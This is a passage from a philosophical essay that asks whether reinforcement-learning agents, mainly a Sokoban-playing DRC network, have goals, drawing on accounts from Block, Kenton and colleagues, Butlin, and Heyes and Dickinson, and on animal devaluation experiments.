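The four Sokoban programs make the same moves in the same levels, so they score the same on either measure. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against judging intelligence by behaviour alone in this way. He imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and produces its next line. It can answer questions as an intelligent person would, but Block denies that it is intelligent. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

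His argument also applies to goals. The tree-search program pushes boxes onto targets because it searches for moves that put them there. There seems to be little reason to think that a list of the program's recorded moves has the same goal.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine is not intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. A defender of the interpretive approach could similarly say that the Sokoban table's behaviour reveals its limits, because it has no move for a new level. This argument works well against tables small enough to build. An open 8 × 8 level with four boxes has about 38 million positions, so a table for it would fit on an ordinary computer. But there are about 10¹⁹ ways to place walls on a board of that size, and a network with two million parameters that solves almost every new level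 can't be relying on a table that covers them all. Good play on many new levels is therefore evidence about what happens inside a system. However, that inference also depends on the system's size, which is a fact about its internals, not its behaviour.

Block also points out that ordinary descriptions of behaviour often assume something about its cause. The same motions could be throwing or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. An observer who says the programs are "trying to get the box to the target" has likewise already assumed a goal.

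### Would the system act differently in a different world?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. They argue that a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent. A rock of the right size can perfectly block a pipe to reduce the flow of water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

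In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing right finds the cheese only 30% of the time, and choosing left finds it 70% of the time. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to choosing left passes the test.

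A related test distinguishes ends from means. Suppose an experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. This test gives an exact meaning to the claim that a system acts for one result and not another, without requiring researchers to find a value inside the system.

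A policy with fixed weights that always goes right fails the first test, because it keeps going right on the worse ice. But if it had been trained on that ice, it would have learned to go left, so the policy and its training process together pass. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't generally regard a trained policy as an agent, but they do regard the system that includes its training as one. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat doesn't adapt, but designers who had known about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

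If the rules of Sokoban changed so that pushing a box left made it move right, but nobody altered the four programs, they would all keep making their old moves. An engineer could fix the tree-search program by changing one rule in its model, and its next search would use the new rule. The DRC's extension kernels also contain part of a transition model, but nobody has shown that a researcher can correct the DRC's play in the same way. If the process that created each program counts as part of the system, all four pass this test. Even the lookup table does, because the engineer would have recorded different moves under the new rules.

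The DRC changes its route when a new wall appears. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is a response to an input, and a table could respond too, since it has a separate row for each arrangement of the board. However, whether something counts as an input or as a change in how the world works depends on how someone models the situation. The most serious objection to the account comes from MacDermott and colleagues, who point out that one can model essentially the same mouse in two ways. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent if the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, but it finds one if the modeller also represents the mechanisms that set the variables.

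Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of actor-critic training similarly depends on the choice of variables. When they model the actor and critic separately, they find two agents. The actor's objective is a high score from the critic, and the critic's is an accurate prediction of reward. When they leave the critic out of the model, they find a single agent whose objective is reward. The DRC's policy could therefore count as pursuing either the critic's score or the reward during training, depending on whether the model includes the critic.

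### Goals from a history of reward

On a common view in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, Butlin extends this idea to learning, which also preserves some features of a system because of their effects. He then asks what more a system needs in order to have a goal.

His example of a system with functions but no goals is AlexNet, an image classifier. During training, AlexNet received the correct label after each guess, and its guesses didn't affect which image came next. Some combination of its weights may have the function of recognising pandas, because training preserved that combination for recognising them, but AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. It still meets the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for agency. On Dretske's account, a system acts when one of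 its internal states indicates something about the environment and learning has made that state cause a certain output.

Butlin adds that the learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value. It has to use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes. In the corridor, for example, we can explain a step right from square 2 by how it helps the agent get the reward later. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because the whole system interacts with its environment over an episode.

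On Butlin's account, the finished policy does not have to contain any values. Butlin counts systems that learn by Monte Carlo control as agents, although this method judges each action by the average total reward that followed it, without representing which states the action leads to. REINFORCE also learns from the total reward after each action, so its policies should also qualify. Frozen policies remain agents because learning of the right kind still explains their outputs. Butlin rejects defining action by the reasoning that immediately precedes it, because a simple Q-learning network does about as little such reasoning as the image classifier AlexNet, yet the two produce their outputs for very different reasons.

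This account has the advantage of providing a standard for success and failure. The CoinRun agent that ran past a relocated coin had learned from rewards for getting coins, so by that standard running past the coin was presumably a mistake. An observer who infers goals only from behaviour might say that the agent successfully pursued a different goal.

The account's main difficulty is that one system can count as an agent while another with the same abilities does not. Butlin accepts this, and denies that a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner is an agent, or that a perfect replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp is one. The chess network Leela is a harder case because its policy looks ahead at least some of the time, yet may not count as an agent on its own. The policy learned to match the results of a search, which is much like supervised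 learning. A reactive network that never looks ahead would still count as an agent if it was trained on reward.

Butlin also excludes systems that plan with a model their programmers supplied, because they have not learned. The tree-search program therefore has no goal on his account, although it is the only one of the four with an explicit objective. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual. This makes the exclusion less strange, but it also means his account does not settle whether the DRC has a goal in either of those senses.

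### Acting without thinking ahead

Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that purposeful behaviour does not require planning. They base their account on actions people take on purpose but without deliberating, as drivers usually do when they brake at a red light. Using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, analytical System 2, they compare model-free agents to System 1 and model-based agents to System 2. Their reasons are that much human behaviour seems to come from System 1 and that philosophers have argued that habitual actions can be intentional.

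Ashton and Franklin test this idea with a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the reward function can stand in for wanting the result. As a substitute for belief, they offer the fact that training made the action more probable because it tended to lead to the result. They treat the third condition as met because the policy acts on what it learned. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because the agent can't predict what its action will do.

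Duff has another test, which asks whether the agent would consider its action a failure if a certain effect had not occurred. Ashton and Franklin propose applying it to agents with value functions by looking for something like disappointment. This version depends on values, and a policy trained with plain REINFORCE has no expectation that a bad result could fall short of. The DRC's critic could lower its estimate after a bad push, but the policy does not use that estimate.

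The comparison with human habits is also weaker than it looks. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who counts an unreflective action as intentional if it is initiated and guided by an intention the person could become conscious of. Unlike the driver, who can explain why she braked, the corridor walker has no such intention. It may be more like a sleepwalker, who could fall under automatism, a legal defence Ashton and Franklin also mention for people who act without awareness. They suggest that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with their training environment, in which case, as with Kenton and colleagues, the purpose does not belong to the policy alone.

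Their description of model-free agents as looking up actions without reflection does not fit the DRC very well either. The DRC forms routes, sometimes abandons them, and solves more levels when it has more time to compute, which is more like System 2.

Some users objected to the suggestion that goal-directed behaviour simply is model-based reinforcement learning on the forum where it appeared. One gave the counterexamples of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play complex video games without a model and seem to be trying to win. The same user also mentioned AlphaZero without its tree search, which is a weaker example because its policy learned from the results of that search.

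Another of the commenter's examples was an agent that solves mazes by always keeping its right hand on the wall. It needs no model and reaches the exit in any maze whose walls are all connected, but it can circle forever if the exit is next to a separate block of wall. "It keeps its hand on the wall" predicts the agent's path in every maze, including those where "it wants to reach the exit" does not. The commenter saw goal-directedness as a matter of degree and considered this agent somewhat goal-directed. That view fits MEG better than a strict division based on whether an agent has a model.

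### Verdicts on the four programs

| What makes something a goal | Lookup table | Reactive network | DRC | Tree-search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal predicts the moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program itself would adapt to new rules | No | No | No | Only if someone updates its model |
| The program and its creation process would adapt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It learned from the effects of its outputs on later reward | No, an engineer copied it | Yes | Yes | No, it learned nothing |
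| It acts from something like desire and belief | Doubtful, since it never learned from reward | Perhaps, together with its training | Perhaps, together with its training | Yes, with its objective and model in those roles |

The reactive network and the DRC get the same verdict in every row. In the first row, this follows from the assumption that all the programs make the same moves. On harder levels, the DRC would probably solve more than the reactive network, so the goal of solving the level would predict the DRC's moves better. But a large enough lookup table of good moves would score equally well, so this measure depends on how well a program plays, not on whether it represents routes.

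The other rows depend on how the programs came about or on what would happen if the rules changed, and the reactive network and the DRC are alike in both respects. Anyone who thinks the DRC's routes bring it closer to having a goal therefore needs a further condition about what happens between the input and the action.

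## Does a goal require weighing outcomes, and does implicit weighing count?

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists who study animal learning, proposed a condition of this kind in 1990. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by its purposes only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about what it causes and a desire for that result. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defended this condition against critics and stressed that the belief and the desire must combine rationally. If a rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food, it should press less if it stops wanting food or if pressing stops bringing food.

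This account is stricter than the interpretive, causal and historical accounts because it concerns what produces each action at the moment of choice. There are also experimental tests for it.

### Spoiling the food

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace the tests to a dispute between two theories of learning. In Edward Thorndike's theory, reward strengthens a link between a situation and an action, and a rat learns nothing about what the action leads to. In Edward Tolman's theory, the rat learns that the action leads to a particular outcome. If Tolman is right, the rat's behaviour should change when the outcome loses its value or when the action no longer produces it.

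Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then they taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for and the others to dislike the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food, those that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the others.

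No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing produced something unpleasant. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference either, because both groups had learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. This procedure is called **outcome devaluation**.

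The corridor's Q-learner would fail it, because its stored scores change only after the agent has eaten the bad food.

Experimenters test whether an animal believes its action produces food by changing what the action does. In contingency degradation, food arrives just as often without the action as with it. In an omission schedule, the action cancels the food. An animal that understands the change and wants the food should stop performing the action.

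Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small light because the light signalled food. On an omission schedule, pecking cancelled the food, so the light stopped being a signal and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Heyes and Dickinson argue that the pigeon was not pecking in order to get food, because the food it got by not pecking made it start pecking again. They were replying to critics who had suggested that an animal might reasonably keep approaching food if approaching still worked some of the time.

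A failed test does not prove that an animal lacks desires, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, rats trained to work for sugar solution while hungry did not change their behaviour when they became thirsty instead, unless they had already tasted the solution while thirsty. They apparently had to learn how valuable the solution was to them when they were thirsty.

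Heyes and Dickinson also warn against inferring beliefs and desires from well-adapted behaviour. Evolution can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its normal surroundings even if the animal has no beliefs or desires, so experimenters have to create situations where the usual connections no longer hold. Training can likewise make a network perform well on levels like those it was trained on without giving it any representation of what its moves achieve.

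### Stored scores and fresh predictions

Rats sometimes fail the devaluation test. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less for devalued food, while rats trained extensively on one lever and one food kept pressing. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual.

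Daw and colleagues attribute the two patterns to two ways of choosing actions. One stores a single number for each action, as a Q-learner does. The other searches a tree of predicted events, such as "pressing delivers a pellet, and entering the food tray obtains it", and works out values at the moment of choice. Only the tree represents which food an action leads to, so only tree search can respond at once when that food loses its value.

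They propose that the brain uses whichever method is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because one new observation can immediately change the values of all the actions that lead up to it, but each step of the search adds error. A cached value takes longer to learn but almost no computation to look up. In their simulations, tree search was more reliable early in training. Caching later took control of the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while tree search kept control of entering the food tray, which is one step away. This matches evidence that rats' visits to the tray remain sensitive to devaluation after long training.

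Many researchers treat "model-free" and "habitual" as near-synonyms, but the two can differ in a trained network. The DRC's training was model-free, yet the network constructs new routes for each level instead of looking up a cached value.

Some agents fall between caching and tree search. A **successor representation** stores how often the agent expects to arrive at each state in the future, with later arrivals counting for less, and keeps the worth of each state separately. To score an action, the agent multiplies the two and adds up the results:

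Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) w(s′)

M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of arrivals at s′ after taking action a in state s, and w(s′) is how much arriving there is worth. Suppose a corridor agent has learned M while always walking right. From square 2, stepping right leads immediately to square 3 and one step later to the food on square 4, so M is 1 for square 3 and 0.9 for square 4. Stepping left delays the food by two steps, so M for square 4 falls to 0.729. If the food is worth 1, right scores 0.9 and left scores 0.729.

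If the agent learns elsewhere that the food is now worth −1, the scores immediately become −0.9 and −0.729, so the agent turns left and passes the devaluation test without simulating any steps.

Now suppose the food is good again, but an experimenter has built a wall between squares 3 and 4 and opened a passage from the left side of square 1 to the food. The experimenter puts the agent on square 3, where it bumps into the wall, and then on square 1, where it finds the passage. The agent corrects its predictions for those two squares, but not its stored predictions for square 2. Back on square 2, it still expects to reach the food by stepping right. A model-based agent would combine the two discoveries and calculate values of 0.9 for stepping left and 0.729 for stepping right.

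| Agent in the corridor | It learns elsewhere that the food is bad | It learns elsewhere that the route has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Keeps walking to the food | Keeps walking right |
| Successor representation | Turns round | Keeps walking right |
| Model-based | Turns round | Turns left |

Passing a devaluation test shows that an agent stores how much an outcome is worth separately from the actions that lead to it, but not that the agent works through those actions when it chooses. Testing for that requires changing both how much the outcome is worth and which actions lead to it, as Heyes and Dickinson's condition requires.

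### Model-based behaviour without looking ahead

A devaluation test yields little information about each animal, since the outcome can lose its value only once. The **two-step task**, which researchers have used mostly with people, gives hundreds of choices per subject. In each round, the subject chooses action A or B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but in 30% of rounds the destinations swap. The subject then makes a second choice in that state, which earns a reward with a probability that drifts over time.

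The informative rounds are those with a rare transition and a reward. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in b by chance and wins. A simple model-free learner learns to favor A and chooses it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of b's value and chooses B, which usually leads there. Researchers therefore look for an interaction between reward and transition type, in which reward makes the subject repeat its choice after a common transition and switch after a rare one.

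In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on this task with an actor-critic method. The network received its previous action and reward along with the current observation. With its weights fixed after training, it still adapted to changing rewards within an episode by updating its activations. Its choices showed the model-based interaction, although it was trained with a model-free learning rule.

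Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) argue in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that this pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. They simulated several agents on a reduced version of the task, where the usual transition happens 80% of the time and each second-step state offers one action. One of these states gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

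One of their agents, "reward-as-cue", never predicts where its actions will lead. It treats the result of the last round as a signal and learns a fixed response to it:

| Last round | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in a | A |
| No reward in a | B |
| Reward in b | B |
| No reward in b | A |

These four habits reproduce the interaction and also work rather well. Between swaps, the last result points to the better action 80% of the time, so the habits earn a reward in about 61% of rounds. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the simple model-free agent earned a reward in 59.4% of rounds and the model-based agent in 64.9%. Training could therefore favour the habits over simple model-free learning.

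Only the last round affects this agent's choice, whereas a model-based agent is also influenced by earlier rounds, with older ones mattering gradually less. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by checking whether earlier rounds affect the choice. But another agent in the simulations uses all its past results to estimate which state is currently better, and has a fixed response to each estimate. Past rounds influence its choices in the same gradually fading way as a model-based agent's, and it earns about as much. Only detailed model fitting distinguished these two agents.

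A recurrent network is well suited to learning this last strategy because its memory can hold the running estimate. So although the choices of Wang and colleagues' network show that it adapts intelligently, the interaction alone doesn't show that it predicts the results of each action before choosing. As with the DRC, researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

### Habits that store no values

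The Q-learner may be the wrong model of habit altogether. In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig return to an older view in which a situation triggers a habitual action without any estimate of what will follow. Habits in their model grow through repetition alone. In a simple form, each time an agent takes action a in a given situation, the strength H of that habit changes by

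H(a) ← H(a) + α (1 − H(a))

and the strengths of the other actions shrink in proportion. With α = 0.1, ten repetitions raise H from 0 to 0.65, whether the action earned food, nothing or an electric shock.

Such an agent needs something else to get it started. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, pair the habit system with a system that learns values. In one simulation, action A earns a reward half the time and B never does, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The value system soon favours B, but the habit system still favours A until the agent has chosen B consistently for a long time. The model reproduces the main findings about habits, including insensitivity to devaluation and to changed contingencies. It also removes a mismatch that Collingwood (2025) describes, in which experimenters define habits as independent of reward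 while most computational models derive them from errors in predicting reward.

REINFORCE resembles this habit rule. Both strengthen whatever the agent did, and REINFORCE strengthens some actions more than others only because their returns are larger. If every return were 1, it would just train the agent to repeat what it had already done. After training, the corridor walker's three probabilities work like habit strengths, even though returns shaped them.

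Miller and colleagues suggest that model-free and model-based learners might both count as goal-directed, because both use expected value. The Q-learner would then be goal-directed even though it fails the devaluation test. The two criteria give different results because the Q-learner assigns values to its actions without representing the value of their outcomes. The devaluation test seems the better guide to whether the agent acts to get food, since an action value that contains no information about food can't explain why the agent seeks food in particular.

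The same chapter discusses a proposal that goal-directed agents need beliefs about their situation. A simulated agent stands in a T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm, and a coloured cue at the bottom shows which. An agent that represents its own uncertainty visits the cue first, while an agent without beliefs heads straight for one arm and fails half the time. The DRC's pacing before its first push slightly resembles visiting the cue, but the whole Sokoban board is already visible, so pacing gives the network more time to compute but no new information.

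### Testing the Sokoban network

The following predictions about how the DRC would do on Heyes and Dickinson's tests are inferences from its design and from the experiments on its routes, not reported results.

The network should do well when the route to a result visibly changes. It already replans when a new wall blocks its route, and moving a target should redirect it too, because the encoder starts routes at targets. It would fail if the change were invisible, such as if each push began to move a box two squares. The network would replan from wherever the box stopped and then make the same mistake, because its kernels extend a route by one square per push.

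Suppose instead that putting a box on a target starts to give a reward of -1 instead of +1. The DRC does not receive the reward as an input and its weights are fixed, so given the same images and starting memory, it computes the same activations and makes the same moves, however many penalties it receives. If getting boxes onto targets is its goal, that goal can change only if the board looks different or someone edits the network. Wang and colleagues' network could react to a bad result because it received its last reward as an input.

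This failure does not show that the DRC lacks a desire. A tree-search program with a fixed score for solving levels would also keep solving them despite the penalties, yet it clearly evaluates outcomes. If an engineer reversed the score, its next search would avoid solving the level. A devaluation experiment tests whether many actions depend on a shared record of what a result is worth. If a system can't update such a record by itself, researchers have to look for the record and change it themselves.

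Researchers testing for a desire would need to change it without changing the agent's beliefs. If they erased a target from the network's activations, the agent would probably stop pushing boxes there, but a rat that no longer believes the lever delivers food also stops pressing it, however hungry it is. The cheese-subtraction experiment by Mini and colleagues has this limitation, since its effect looks more like a lost belief than a lost desire.

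Researchers could imitate devaluation by leaving the agent's record of the target in place and reversing its influence on the routes, for example by changing the sign of the weights through which targets start routes. If the agent then used its routes competently to keep boxes away from targets, the edit would have changed something like a desire. If it wandered aimlessly instead, the result would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have broken the planner.

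Retraining would allow a closer copy of Adams and Dickinson's experiment:

1. Train a DRC on levels with red and blue targets that earn the same reward, where any box can go to either colour and there are more targets than boxes.
2. Train it a little more on tiny levels in which a box starts next to a red target and pushing it on costs 1.
3. Fix the weights and test the network on large levels, where the first pushes are far from any target.

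A network that had learned only to avoid the last push would still set off towards red targets and then stop short. One that used a shared record of red targets' value would plan routes to blue targets from the start. A second network, retrained with blue as the penalised colour, would serve the same purpose as the control rats. The researchers should also use probes to confirm that the first network still recognises red targets, since retraining might have made it ignore them.

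### Search that nobody wrote

Butlin's condition for acting for reasons is that a reinforcement learner searches forward with a model of its environment. The search can be either programmed or learned. MuZero meets this condition by design. Whether the DRC meets it depends on what counts as a model and what counts as searching forward.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* shows that the DRC has at least part of a model, but this model leaves out some important things. For example, no one has found weights that predict which parts of the board the player will be able to reach after a push.

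The network searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It would be odd to count the backward search as evidence against the network having goals, since people often reason from an end to the means, as when someone who has to be in Paris at noon works out which train to catch. If anything, searching from the target is closer to this kind of reasoning than trying out moves from the current position.

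Unlike the tree-search program, the DRC learned from reward, so it also meets the historical condition that Butlin set in *Machine learning, functions and goals*. On a generous reading, it searches with what it learned, which makes it a candidate under both of his conditions. The reactive network meets only the historical one.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a more general criterion, under which the essential property of an agent is that it can model counterfactually what its actions would lead to. The level with two equally good routes is some evidence that the DRC meets this criterion, because the DRC represents pushes along the losing route that it never makes. But a counterfactual model of an outcome should include what else would be different, and a path channel mainly marks the squares that a box would leave.

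A reason for acting also has to count in favour of the action. If the routes were only predictions of where boxes could go, they would not give the network a reason to push a box one way rather than another. In the DRC, the preference for one direction over another comes largely from how activation spreads. Whether such a preference can count as a desire is a version of an older dispute about computers and minds.

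### A queen that comes out early

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a designer's complaint that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description is useful because an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contains no such rule. The tendency results from many instructions about other things.

Dennett concludes that a system can have an attitude that isn't explicitly represented anywhere in it. The DRC's preference for short routes is a close parallel, because no activation stores it.

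In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied to Dennett that when a belief or desire causes behaviour, the system must contain an explicit representation with that content. On this view, "get the queen out early" describes the program's play but isn't one of the representations that produce it. Fodor required the data a program works on to be explicit, but allowed its instructions to be implicit. If a system had to consult a written rule before every operation, it would need another rule for consulting the first, and so on without end, so it must perform some operations without consulting a rule.

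By Fodor's standard, the DRC's channels explicitly represent targets and planned moves. But the network's data do not include "boxes should be on targets", which is implicit in how the weights respond to a target. Fodor could therefore say that the network represents targets without representing any goal for them.

This answer would also treat equivalent search programs differently. One programmer might store the number 10 in a table as the value of a solved level, and another might write an instruction that returns 10 when every box is on a target. Both programs would examine the same positions and choose the same moves, so it is hard to believe that only the first has the goal of solving the level.

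In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that information is explicit for a system to the extent that the system can get at it in a short and fixed time. The number 323 determines its factors, 17 and 19, but a reader who sees "323" still has to work them out, so the factors are not explicit for that reader. Kirsh's definition differs from common usage, in which people tend to call information explicit if they can point to it, like a sentence on a page.

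Kirsh's criterion distinguishes explicit from implicit information in the DRC. The planned direction on a box's square is explicit, because the next layer can use it at once. The information about which of two routes is shorter is implicit, because the network has to extend both routes to determine it, which takes longer for longer routes. The expected return is explicit in the critic's output, but only for the critic, since the policy does not use that output.

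### What a preference does, whatever its form

If explicitness is a matter of use, one can drop the question of format and ask what the network's preferences do. The argument that the DRC weighs outcomes then goes like this:

1. A system weighs outcomes if something inside it depends on where the available actions lead, makes the system favour actions that lead to better results, and would make it favour different ones if different results were better.
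2. Anything that plays this causal role counts, whether it is a stored number, a pattern of activations or the way in which activations spread.
3. Activation along the DRC's routes plays this role.
4. Therefore the DRC weighs outcomes, though implicitly.

The case for the first two premises is that we already rely on causal role when we judge whether animals have goals. Adams and Dickinson made a food less valuable to rats and observed that they pressed the lever less, without finding a number for the food's worth in the rats' brains. Requiring a particular format from a network but not from a rat would need a justification. Fodor would reply that the rat must also represent the food's worth explicitly, but the devaluation test does not show this, because rats would pass it equally well if the worth were implicit in how their neurons interact.

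The second premise is narrow enough to exclude the lookup table, because nothing in the table represents the value of a solved level. It also excludes the value-free habit, whose strength is the same whatever the action leads to, and the Q-learner, at least until experience has corrected its scores.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. In its favour, many routes start at targets, routes that run into walls lose activation, and the remaining activation helps decide the next push. One reply is that this is a local preference between paths rather than an evaluation of outcomes. Water running downhill also takes one path over another at every point, and it reaches a valley without comparing valleys. In the DRC, the stronger direction on a square may belong to the better-established piece of route, so a longer route with a head start could beat a shorter one.

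The comparison with water is overstated, because water responds only to the slope where it is, while activation that spreads back from a target can affect the first push before any box has moved. Locality isn't a fault in itself, since value iteration is local too. The information that passes between squares is what matters, and in the DRC it seems to be little more than whether a route connects a box to a target.

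The evidence therefore supports the third premise only for a coarse kind of weighing, which distinguishes reaching a target from not reaching it. This would not help an agent choose between a near pill and a distant ghost in Mini PacMan, but it may still be enough for a goal. Someone who wants to catch the last train needs to know which routes reach the station in time, but doesn't need to rank them.

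Even this coarse reading assumes that the network favours a connected route because of the result at its end. The network might instead be completing lines between two kinds of mark, which training rewarded because boxes then ended up on targets. The two descriptions predict the same play on ordinary levels, but different play if researchers reverse the influence of targets while leaving the network's record of them intact. After this change, there is no reason to expect sensible play from a network that only completes lines. If the DRC instead planned many moves ahead to keep boxes off the targets, it would meet Heyes and Dickinson's condition at least in outline, with its kernels serving as the belief and the influence of the targets as the desire.
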